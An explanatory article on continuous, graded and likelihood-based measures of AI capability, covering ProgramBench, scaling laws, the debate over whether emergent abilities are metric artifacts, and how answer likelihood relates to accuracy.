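# Continuous and partial-credit measures of AI capability before pass-fail success

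## What pass-fail tests miss and which finer measures exist

Researchers usually test artificial intelligence (AI) models by setting them tasks, and most of these tests are pass-fail, so an attempt scores one if the whole task is right and zero otherwise. These scores are easy to interpret, but they don't show how close a failed attempt came. Several generations of models can all score zero on a task while their ability to do it grows. Continuous and partial-credit measures are meant to detect that growth before the first full success. They include the probability a model gives to the correct answer, the share of many attempts that succeed, how far a model gets through a sequence of steps, and points for the parts of a task it finishes. They matter most to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a score that stays at zero until a model has the ability leaves no time to prepare.

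### Nine models with the same score

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models could rebuild existing software. For each program, a model received a runnable copy and the user documentation, but not the source code, and had to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, compare the new version's behaviour with the original's, and a program counts as resolved only if the new version passes every test. All nine models resolved 0.0 percent of the programs.

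*programbench original results* (2026), a blog's reproduction of the project's published tables, lists the best score any of the nine reached on each program. The best copy of the file manager nnn passed 98.1 percent of 477 tests, failing about nine. The best copy of FFmpeg passed 5.3 percent of 3,050 tests, failing nearly 2,900. Both results count as zero in the headline figure.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3.0 percent of the programs, its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6 percent. The other six models did so on none. The gap between the two Opus models is a single program out of 200, which is weak evidence that one is better. The 95 percent cutoff is also a threshold, and it still leaves six models tied at zero. Only the share of tests passed on each program, which Yang and colleagues also report, separates those six.

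The paper is dated 6 May 2026, and by 12 May Lieret (2026) had announced that a newer model, GPT-5.5, had solved the first task. The earlier scores, all zeros, could not have shown whether that first success was days or years away.

Failed attempts on other tests contain as much unreported success. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) is a set of tests built around research work for agents, which are models that carry out a task by running commands and using tools. When agents' overall score for a task was zero, they still passed between 52 and 66 percent of the individual test cases on average.

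### Probabilities, loss and scaling laws

The finest of these measures come from how a language model produces text. A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where a common method keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole but splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". At each point in a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

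A tester can use the same probabilities to score a text that the model did not write, such as the correct answer to a question. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

$$\text{likelihood}=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_j$ is the probability the model assigns to token $j$ given the earlier tokens. This product is the likelihood of the text. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle when a text has many tokens. Loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a lower loss means the model assigned the text a higher probability.

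Suppose that a correct answer has three tokens and that a model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. In the second position, the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.6. The likelihood of the correct answer is 0.072. A later model raises the second probability from 0.1 to 0.4, while the wrong token falls to 0.5. The likelihood of the correct answer quadruples to 0.288, and the average loss per token falls from 0.88 to 0.41. If both models always write their most probable token, both answer wrongly and score zero on a pass-fail test.

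Training a language model largely means lowering its loss. An algorithm goes through a very large amount of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable. Training compute, the total amount of calculation this takes, is usually approximated as proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

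Loss tends to fall in a regular way as compute grows. A scaling law is a curve fitted to that relationship, and its basic form is

$$L(C)=L_\infty+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Model size or the amount of data can take the place of compute. The exponent $\alpha$ is often small. At an illustrative value of 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11 percent of the loss above the floor. On logarithmic axes the part above the floor forms a straight line, so developers can train several small models, fit the line and estimate the loss of a large model before paying for it.

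Zhao treats these curves as regularities within one family of models, data and training methods, which can break when any of those changes. The curves also describe an average over a lot of text. A model's loss alone does not establish whether it can complete a particular task because, as Zhao notes, loss can decline smoothly while a thresholded score changes abruptly.

### What dangerous-capability evaluations are for

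A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone to make a biological weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that evaluation cover sustained planning, tool use and work under reduced supervision, and that it continue after release, because a system may acquire new tools or responsibilities. According to the paper, the value of evaluation ultimately depends on whether the findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards. Findings can influence these only if they arrive early enough.

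The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks in a series of steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) says that tracking progress in this area helps governments prepare. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range Cooling Tower, as had every other model tested on it, but a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. The pass-fail result therefore rose from zero to 30 percent between two versions of one model. For its other range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI also plots the average number of steps each model completes, which can rise well before any model reaches the end.

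### Pass-fail, graded and continuous scores

A pass-fail metric gives each attempt one of two values. A continuous metric can change by any small amount as a model's outputs change. Likelihood is continuous because it changes with any shift in the probability of a single token. A graded score has a limited number of levels, but more than two, and many scores loosely called continuous are graded.

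*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test for agents that operate websites, shows the difference. Its partial completion score is the share of a task's requirements that the agent meets:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i$$

Each $b_i$ is one if the agent meets requirement $i$ and zero otherwise, and the task counts as a success only when $S=1$. A task with nine requirements has ten possible scores, which is finer than pass-fail. But each requirement is still pass-fail, so if an agent improves at one without yet meeting it, the score stays the same.

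A graded score can behave like a pass-fail one. In *WebArena-Pro*, some requirements have prerequisites, and if a prerequisite fails, everything that depends on it counts as failed. If a task had eight requirements that all depended on logging in, an agent that could do all eight but could not log in would score zero. Once it learned to log in, its score would jump to one.

*ClawForge* (2026), a test for agents that work through a command line, allows more detailed scoring. Each check $i$ has a score $s_i$ from zero to one and a weight $w_i$, and the task score is the weighted average $\sum w_i s_i / \sum w_i$. This average is continuous only if at least one check is. If every check scores either zero or one, the task score can take only a limited set of values, which the weights can space unevenly.

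A success rate can also look continuous when it isn't. With one attempt at each of 200 programs, the rate moves in steps of half a percentage point. The underlying chance of success can take any value, but a tester observes only a count of successes. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten attempts in a row about nine times out of ten.

### Four kinds of finer signal

Zhao represents a model as passing a test when a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. For most practical tasks, nobody can observe such a score directly or be sure that a single one exists, so testers use four kinds of substitute.

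| Signal | What it records | Type of score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | The probability the model gives to the correct answer | Continuous | Token probabilities from inside the model; a reference answer |
| Success frequency | The share of many attempts that complete the whole task | Graded estimate of a continuous probability | Many runs; a reliable check for success |
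| Conditional success at milestones | Among runs that reach one milestone, the share that reach a later one | Graded estimate of a continuous probability | A task broken into ordered, checkable stages; enough runs at each stage |
| Partial credit | Points for the completed parts of an unfinished task | Usually graded | A task broken into parts; tests or a marking scheme for each |

Which signal a tester can use depends on these requirements. Answer likelihood takes little computation, but it requires a known correct answer in a fixed wording. Software rebuilding tasks have no such answer. When GPT-5.5 solved its first *ProgramBench* task at two different settings, it wrote one solution in C and the other in Python. The probability of the original source code would have been a poor guide to its chance of writing either solution.

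Measuring success frequency requires no reference text, only a way to recognise success, but it can take many runs. Testers often summarise these runs as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Milestones measure progress even in runs that later fail. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds simulated networks for cyberattack tests, defines conditional success as the number of runs that reach a later stage divided by the number that reached the earlier one. If 20 of 50 runs break into the first machine and two of those reach the second, conditional success is 10 percent, although only 4 percent of all runs reached the second machine. The 10 percent figure is based on 20 runs rather than 50, which makes it less certain.

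A pass-fail test of whether a model finishes a long video game misses partial progress. According to the LessWrong post *claude plays pokemon opus 4 5 follow up*, Claude Opus 4.5 won all eight badges in a Pokémon game and reached Victory Road, a late stage, but had not finished. A later post, *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed the game. It also warns against comparing the models' step counts, because Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in one turn. Badges avoid this problem because earning one is the same achievement for either model.

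Partial credit suits tasks whose parts have no strict order. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, bases its main ranking on partial credit because this separates models that complete most of a task from those that fail outright. It also reports how often a model succeeds at least once in eight attempts, which indicates the most it can do, and how often it succeeds in all eight, which measures consistency.

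A good argument for keeping pass-fail scores is that final success has an obvious meaning, while scores for the process leading up to it depend on contestable choices about what deserves credit. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) acknowledges this danger but replies that every metric involves choices. It recommends reporting outcome and process separately, with final success still visible. This is sound advice for early warning, since a combined score could rise without showing whether any model had completed a task.

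### Early, smooth and predictive

A finer score is useful as a warning only to the extent that it meets three separate conditions.

- **Does it move early?** An early measure rises while full success is still at or near zero.
- **Does it move smoothly?** A smooth measure changes without long flat stretches followed by jumps, so that past values give some basis for extrapolation.
- **Does its movement predict success?** With a predictive measure, a rise tells a tester something about when, or on which tasks, full success will follow.

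In *ProgramBench*, some copies passed more than 95 percent of their tests while every model's pass-fail score was still zero. It is much less clear how well this partial credit predicts later success. Yang and colleagues consider the share of tests passed meaningful only for comparing models, because a single failed test can reflect a fundamental flaw and the share does not reliably track how much of the program works. A copy that fails only 2 percent of its tests may have a few oversights or lack a piece of its design.

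The relation between partial and full success can also vary between models. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, the share of test cases passed exceeded the share of tasks fully passed by 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the gap was largest for weaker agents. A tester who estimated this relation from weak agents would misjudge strong ones.

Loss often declines smoothly, but it is an average, and an average can change smoothly even when its components change abruptly. Zhao describes a simple model of learning in which a network acquires many separate skills, the most frequently used first. In this model, total loss falls steadily while each rare skill appears suddenly, so the loss curve doesn't show when the network acquires any one of them.

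Success frequency measures what the tester wants to know, but it can detect a capability late. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success reaches one half only when the true success rate is about 7 percent. More attempts can detect the capability earlier, but they require more resources.

Testers can use the scores of existing models to check whether a measure shows progress early and changes smoothly. To check whether it predicts success, they also need results from later models that succeed. For a dangerous capability, that means waiting for the event they wanted to anticipate.

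## The argument that sudden abilities are an artifact of the metric

When a model's pass-fail score jumps up from zero, either the model improved abruptly or it improved gradually while the score stayed at zero. Researchers made the main arguments for both explanations in 2022 and 2023, using models such as GPT-3 that are now several generations old.

### The 2022 definition of emergent abilities

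*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until scale (training compute or number of parameters) reaches some threshold, then rises well above that level. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. Critics later named the two parts of this definition sharpness, meaning that the ability appears over a narrow range of scale, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said beforehand where that range would be.

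Arithmetic became the standard example of a sudden ability. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. Results on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, illustrate how hard such jumps are to predict. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model of broadly the same kind with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

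Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists such cases. They include 67 from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks written by many researchers, and 51 from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

Wei and colleagues treated the model size at which an ability appears as variable. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues also suggested that counting a long answer only when every character matches can hide small improvements until they look like a jump. They judged this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

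### How a smooth improvement can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the suspicion about metrics into a full argument with three premises.

The first is that a model's error on a single token falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, the paper assumes that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, but the argument would work with any smooth decline. The typical probability of a correct token, $p=e^{-\text{loss}}$, then rises smoothly towards one.

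The next premise concerns exact match, a pass-fail metric that requires every token of the answer to be right. Let $L$ be the number of tokens in the answer (a length here, not a loss). If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, regardless of the others, it gets the first two right with probability $p\times p$, the first three with probability $p\times p\times p$, and all of them with probability

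$$\text{accuracy}=p^{L}=e^{-L\times\text{loss}}$$

The paper contrasts this with token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the expected distance is about $L(1-p)$, which falls linearly as $p$ rises. For a ten-token answer, the two scores behave as follows.

| Probability of each correct token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected number of wrong tokens |
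|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens and adds less than three percentage points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more and adds 32 points.

The last premise is that test sets are too small to measure low success rates. On a 20-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent would almost always score zero, and one with a true accuracy of 2.8 percent would do so more than half the time. Accuracy can therefore grow almost thirtyfold while the published score stays at zero. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often have too few large models to show the steep part of the curve in detail. In their own GPT-3 experiments, the two largest models available had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

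Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model makes only one choice and no probabilities multiply. The usual score is one if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise. With two options, increasing that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one. The Brier score is a continuous alternative that measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. With two options, its simplest form is the squared difference between one and the probability of the correct option, so the same increase changes it only from 0.26 to 0.24.

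### The independence assumption

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind $p^L$ is false, but say the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. Multiplying token probabilities correctly gives the likelihood of any answer, but the formula uses one average value of $p$ for every token of every question. If a model has $p=1$ on half of the questions and $p=0.8$ on the rest, its average is 0.9, and the formula gives an accuracy of 35 percent on ten-token answers. The model's actual accuracy is about 55 percent.

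Experiments on newer models confirm that the formula predicts accuracy poorly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing lists. They report that a formula based on independent errors fits the data badly, and argue that errors at different positions are correlated. In their own formula, accuracy stays near one for short tasks and then declines as a power of the length, which is slower than the exponential decline of $p^L$. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks fell faster than $p^L$ as the output grew longer, with earlier steps affecting the error rate of later ones. Exact-match accuracy would still rise late under either pattern, so the explanation of the jump holds, but the accuracy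 to expect from a given $p$ is much less certain.

### The evidence from 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped suddenly as model size increased, but performance on the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models answered correctly more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ implies.

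This is the most direct evidence in the paper because the models and their answers stay fixed and only the scoring changes. It is stronger evidence against the claim that small models lack the ability altogether than against the claim that it appears suddenly. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that the graph of the enlarged test uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10 percent to 100 percent looks no larger than one from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. On the longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest model. They also find the edit-distance curves less regular than the original paper describes.

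Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument more broadly using published BIG-Bench results. If abilities appeared suddenly inside the models, performance should jump under most reasonable metrics. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an emergence score, which divides the full range of performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Of the emergent abilities Wei labelled by hand in BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

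These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often each metric is used. If BIG-Bench mainly used those two, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The emergence score also needs a cutoff. Berti and colleagues give it as 100, which they consider too strict. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The last step is plainly a jump, but the emergence score is only 8.5. That is also below the more lenient cutoff of 20 that they propose, which suggests that the score is unsuited to such short series.

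Chance may account for some of the reported cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). With that many, noise alone is likely to make a few curves jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used LaMDA's public outputs to rescore tasks that showed a jump under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when the tasks were scored with the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks. A smooth Brier score does not make accuracy predictable, because accuracy depends on how the model divides the probability remaining after the correct answer among the wrong options.

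Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when success required several correct classifications in a row. The experiments prove that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

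### When only the exact answer matters

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and provide little evidence of whether the model can add.

Token edit distance can misrepresent how close a wrong answer is to the right one. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is one token, a model that answers 2724 has made a single-token error, the smallest possible, although its answer is off by 7,000. An improvement in edit distance may therefore mean that the model has learned what answers look like rather than how to add.

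Wei is right about usefulness, but his point doesn't establish whether the ability developed suddenly. Although a user needs the right answer, a forecaster can use any measure that rises earlier and has a stable relation to right answers. Wei accepts this and writes that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it could predict exact-match performance, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

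Some critics had also argued that jumps appear only because researchers plot scale on a logarithmic axis. Wei answered that the jump in arithmetic remains visible on a linear axis, and that developers do increase model size by multiples, as with the PaLM models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends Schaeffer's formula from model size to compute, with a result that accommodates both views. Accuracy rises very gradually when plotted against compute and more abruptly when plotted against its logarithm. The logarithmic plot is the relevant one for early warning, because a rise that is gradual in units of compute can still fall entirely between two successive models.

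### Jumps on single-step tasks

Alex Tamkin, then a research scientist at Anthropic, raised a different objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). He said that some jumps remain when a task needs only one prediction, or when the metric is continuous. Jumps on single-prediction tasks do not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because their argument about thresholds covers multiple-choice questions. A jump under a continuous metric would be a counterexample.

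In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that performance on three BIG-Bench tasks requiring a written answer jumped under every available metric, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for wording that overlaps with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that BLEU and ROUGE scores themselves change sharply with small changes in the error rate. In their simulations, both scores dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent.

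One of Wei's examples is harder to explain in this way. On a task of transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss on the correct answers has a large kink, even though loss has no threshold that could create one. Later experiments, including those in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), also found sudden changes or sharply divided outcomes under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that language models may have emergent abilities, and claimed only that some earlier reports appear to be mirages.

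### Choosing the smooth metric afterwards

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that the argument may involve hindsight bias. Researchers may look for a smooth metric only after a task has jumped on the natural pass-fail one, and then settle on whichever metric removes the jump. Before the jump, a tester has many candidate measures and no way to know which one will predict success. An ability that nobody has thought to test has no measure at all. People often discover such abilities by using a deployed model and noticing whether it does something useful, which usually depends on the pass-fail result.

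Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial defence against the charge that they chose their metrics in hindsight. Token edit distance and the Brier score are general-purpose metrics, and the Brier score dates from 1950, so nobody designed it to smooth out GPT-3's results. A tester could commit to these metrics now and see whether they improve smoothly on new tasks and models. If they consistently did, choosing metrics in hindsight could not explain the result.

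That defence works less well for tasks without a standard continuous metric. The DeepMind document gives the example of code generation, where it says there is no straightforward alternative to the pass rate. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, adds that researchers may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it.

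The DeepMind document nevertheless predicts that general capabilities will grow fairly continuously with compute, data and research effort, based partly on the size of past jumps. Its literature search found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent. Two examples are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, and each involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute. Most reported jumps were 50 percentage points or less. This evidence comes from the pass-fail scores themselves, so the hindsight objection does not apply to it.

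### Smooth curves that do not give forecasts

A smoothly rising measure doesn't always let testers predict when a model will succeed. *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. A coach can predict when the athlete will first clear the hurdle because the coach knows its height. Testers of a language model may have a smooth curve without knowing what value on it corresponds to success.

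In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving among small models whose task scores were near random. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the task scores would rise. In Quanta Magazine, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly criticized the 2023 paper for not explaining how to predict when, or under which metrics, an abrupt improvement will occur.

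The $p^L$ formula can help explain an apparent jump in three-digit addition. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies for GPT-3 of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. According to the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy equals $L$ times the loss, which gives 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models. A power law through the first two values predicts an accuracy of 72 percent for the largest model, not far from the actual 80, so the results are consistent with a smooth curve.

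The same calculation would have been risky as a forecast because it rests on two points, and the lower one comes from a handful of correct answers. If the smallest model's accuracy had been 0.5 percent, the prediction would have been 81 percent; at 1.5 percent, it would have been 63 percent. A scaling law for ordinary text could not have replaced the missing data, because general loss falls much more slowly with compute. Under the formula, the loss on these sums fell by a factor of 11 between the two larger models, for about 13 times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the part of a model's general loss above its floor takes roughly 90 times the compute.

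Longer tasks magnify small errors in the forecast of $p$. Suppose a tester predicts that a future model will get each of 100 steps right with probability 0.98, give or take 0.01. The predicted chance of completing the task is then 13 percent, with a range of 5 to 37 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the corresponding result for task length. If accuracy were the same at every step, raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent would extend the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. In the paper's experiments, accuracy varied from step to step, and the paper notes that models may also correct their own mistakes. A tester would have to predict these effects too.

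## The likelihood of the correct answer as a measure of ability

The $p^L$ formula replaces the probabilities of an answer's tokens with a single average. A tester with access to the actual probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold, can compute the likelihood of the correct answer directly. Whether a rise in this likelihood reflects ability depends on the kind of task and on how the tester converts the likelihood into a score.

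### Scoring a reference answer

The tester gives the model the question followed by the reference answer, as if the model had already written it, and adds up the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities:

$$\log P(a\mid q)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(a_j\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a$ is the reference answer, with tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$. If the system picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, $P(a\mid q)$ is the chance that its response begins with exactly $a$.

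The sum of log-probabilities is less suitable for comparing answers of different lengths, because every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, and another has six tokens with probabilities of 0.7 each. Their likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.12, so the short answer has the higher sum, but the long one has the higher average per token. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also describes dividing the sum by the answer's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

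When models share a tokenizer, the sum and the average for a fixed answer show the same trend, because one is a constant multiple of the other. The choice between them matters when a tester compares different answers or pools questions whose answers differ in length.

Dividing log-likelihood by answer length does not fully remove the effect of length. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that log-likelihood still correlated with answer length after division by bytes. This is likely in part because the start of an answer is the hardest to predict. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty of Llama 3.1 8B at each position of its answers to trivia questions and found that it peaked at the first token, then dropped sharply. That difficult first token has less weight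 in the average when the answer is longer.

Averaging over tokens can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58. The model gave the correct answer, "Volvo", a likelihood of 0.012 and the wrong answer, "BMW Group", 0.001. After averaging, the scores were 0.110 and 0.114, so the wrong answer ranked higher.

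### Different words for the same answer

A language model can give the correct answer a low probability because it gives a higher one to a different wording. One question in a commonsense test asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub". The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so the probability given to "bathtub" leaves less for the listed answer. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem after this competition between wordings. In another of their examples, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

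To correct for this, they take the answer's log-likelihood after the question and subtract its log-likelihood after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". The difference measures how much the question raises the probability of that wording, so a rare phrase no longer scores lower just because it is rare. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on three multiple-choice tests when the option with the highest score counts as its answer.

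| Test | Summed log-likelihood | Average per token | Adjusted for rare wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

Each rule does best on one test, and on two of the tests the choice of rule changes the same model's accuracy by more than 20 points. A tester who chose the rule after seeing the results could make a model look much better or worse. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, therefore fixes a rule for each task. These rules generally perform nearly as well as the best rule for each model.

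Testers can calculate a limit on the effect of competition between wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that synonyms cannot change the chosen option if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If a model assigns 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle", only 0.10 remains, which is too little to close the gap of 0.20. Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5 percent of the answers from models trained to follow instructions.

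Accuracy did not always rise when models assigned more probability to the answer options, and for some models it fell substantially. A model can therefore raise the likelihood of the correct answer by learning which words count as answers, without getting better at picking the correct one.

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation. The first step turns the log-likelihood of the correct option back into a probability. This probability is a share of everything the model could write, so the options together usually receive much less than one. The next step divides by their total:

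$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{correct})=\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid q)}{\sum_i P(\text{option}_i\mid q)}$$

The tester can turn these renormalised probabilities into a Brier score by summing the squared errors over all options. Lower is still better, but with two options the score is twice the simple form given earlier. The last step is accuracy, which depends only on whether the correct option has the highest probability.

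On a question with two options, a smaller model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the correct option and 0.05 to the wrong one. A larger model assigns them 0.20 and 0.25, respectively.

| Score | Smaller model | Larger model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the correct option | 2.30 | 1.61 | Better |
| Probability of the correct option, out of everything the model could write | 0.10 | 0.20 | Better |
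| Probability of the correct option, renormalised over the options | 0.67 | 0.44 | Worse |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.62 | Worse |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | Worse |

The correct answer became twice as likely, yet the model went from right to wrong.

The researchers tested five model families, with models ranging from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the correct answer's log-likelihood. Renormalising over the answer options cut that share to about 40 percent. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The scores ranked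 in the same order in at least 82 percent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

These results qualify the 2023 argument about metrics. That argument used the Brier score as a smooth substitute for accuracy, but the Brier score still depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, so it is much less closely related to compute than log-likelihood is.

A high correlation with compute is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The study measured trends among existing models and did not try to predict the score of a model left out of the calculation. Log-likelihood could follow compute closely on a question only because larger models are better at producing text that looks like an answer.

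### Why wrong options weaken the trend

The renormalised probability depends on the ratio between the correct option and the wrong ones, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\log P(\text{correct})-\log P(\text{wrong})$$

In the two-option example, the first term rises by 0.69 and the second by 1.61, so the difference falls from 0.69 to −0.22. The difference between two quantities can rise or fall even when both rise steadily with compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together. But among cases with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

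Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model's top choice is correct. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, its top choice is wrong.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because the average probability of wrong options doesn't show on which questions a wrong option is more probable than the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether these trends could be extrapolated accurately. Another approach is to fit a curve directly from likelihood to accuracy, which has worked in some cases and failed in others.

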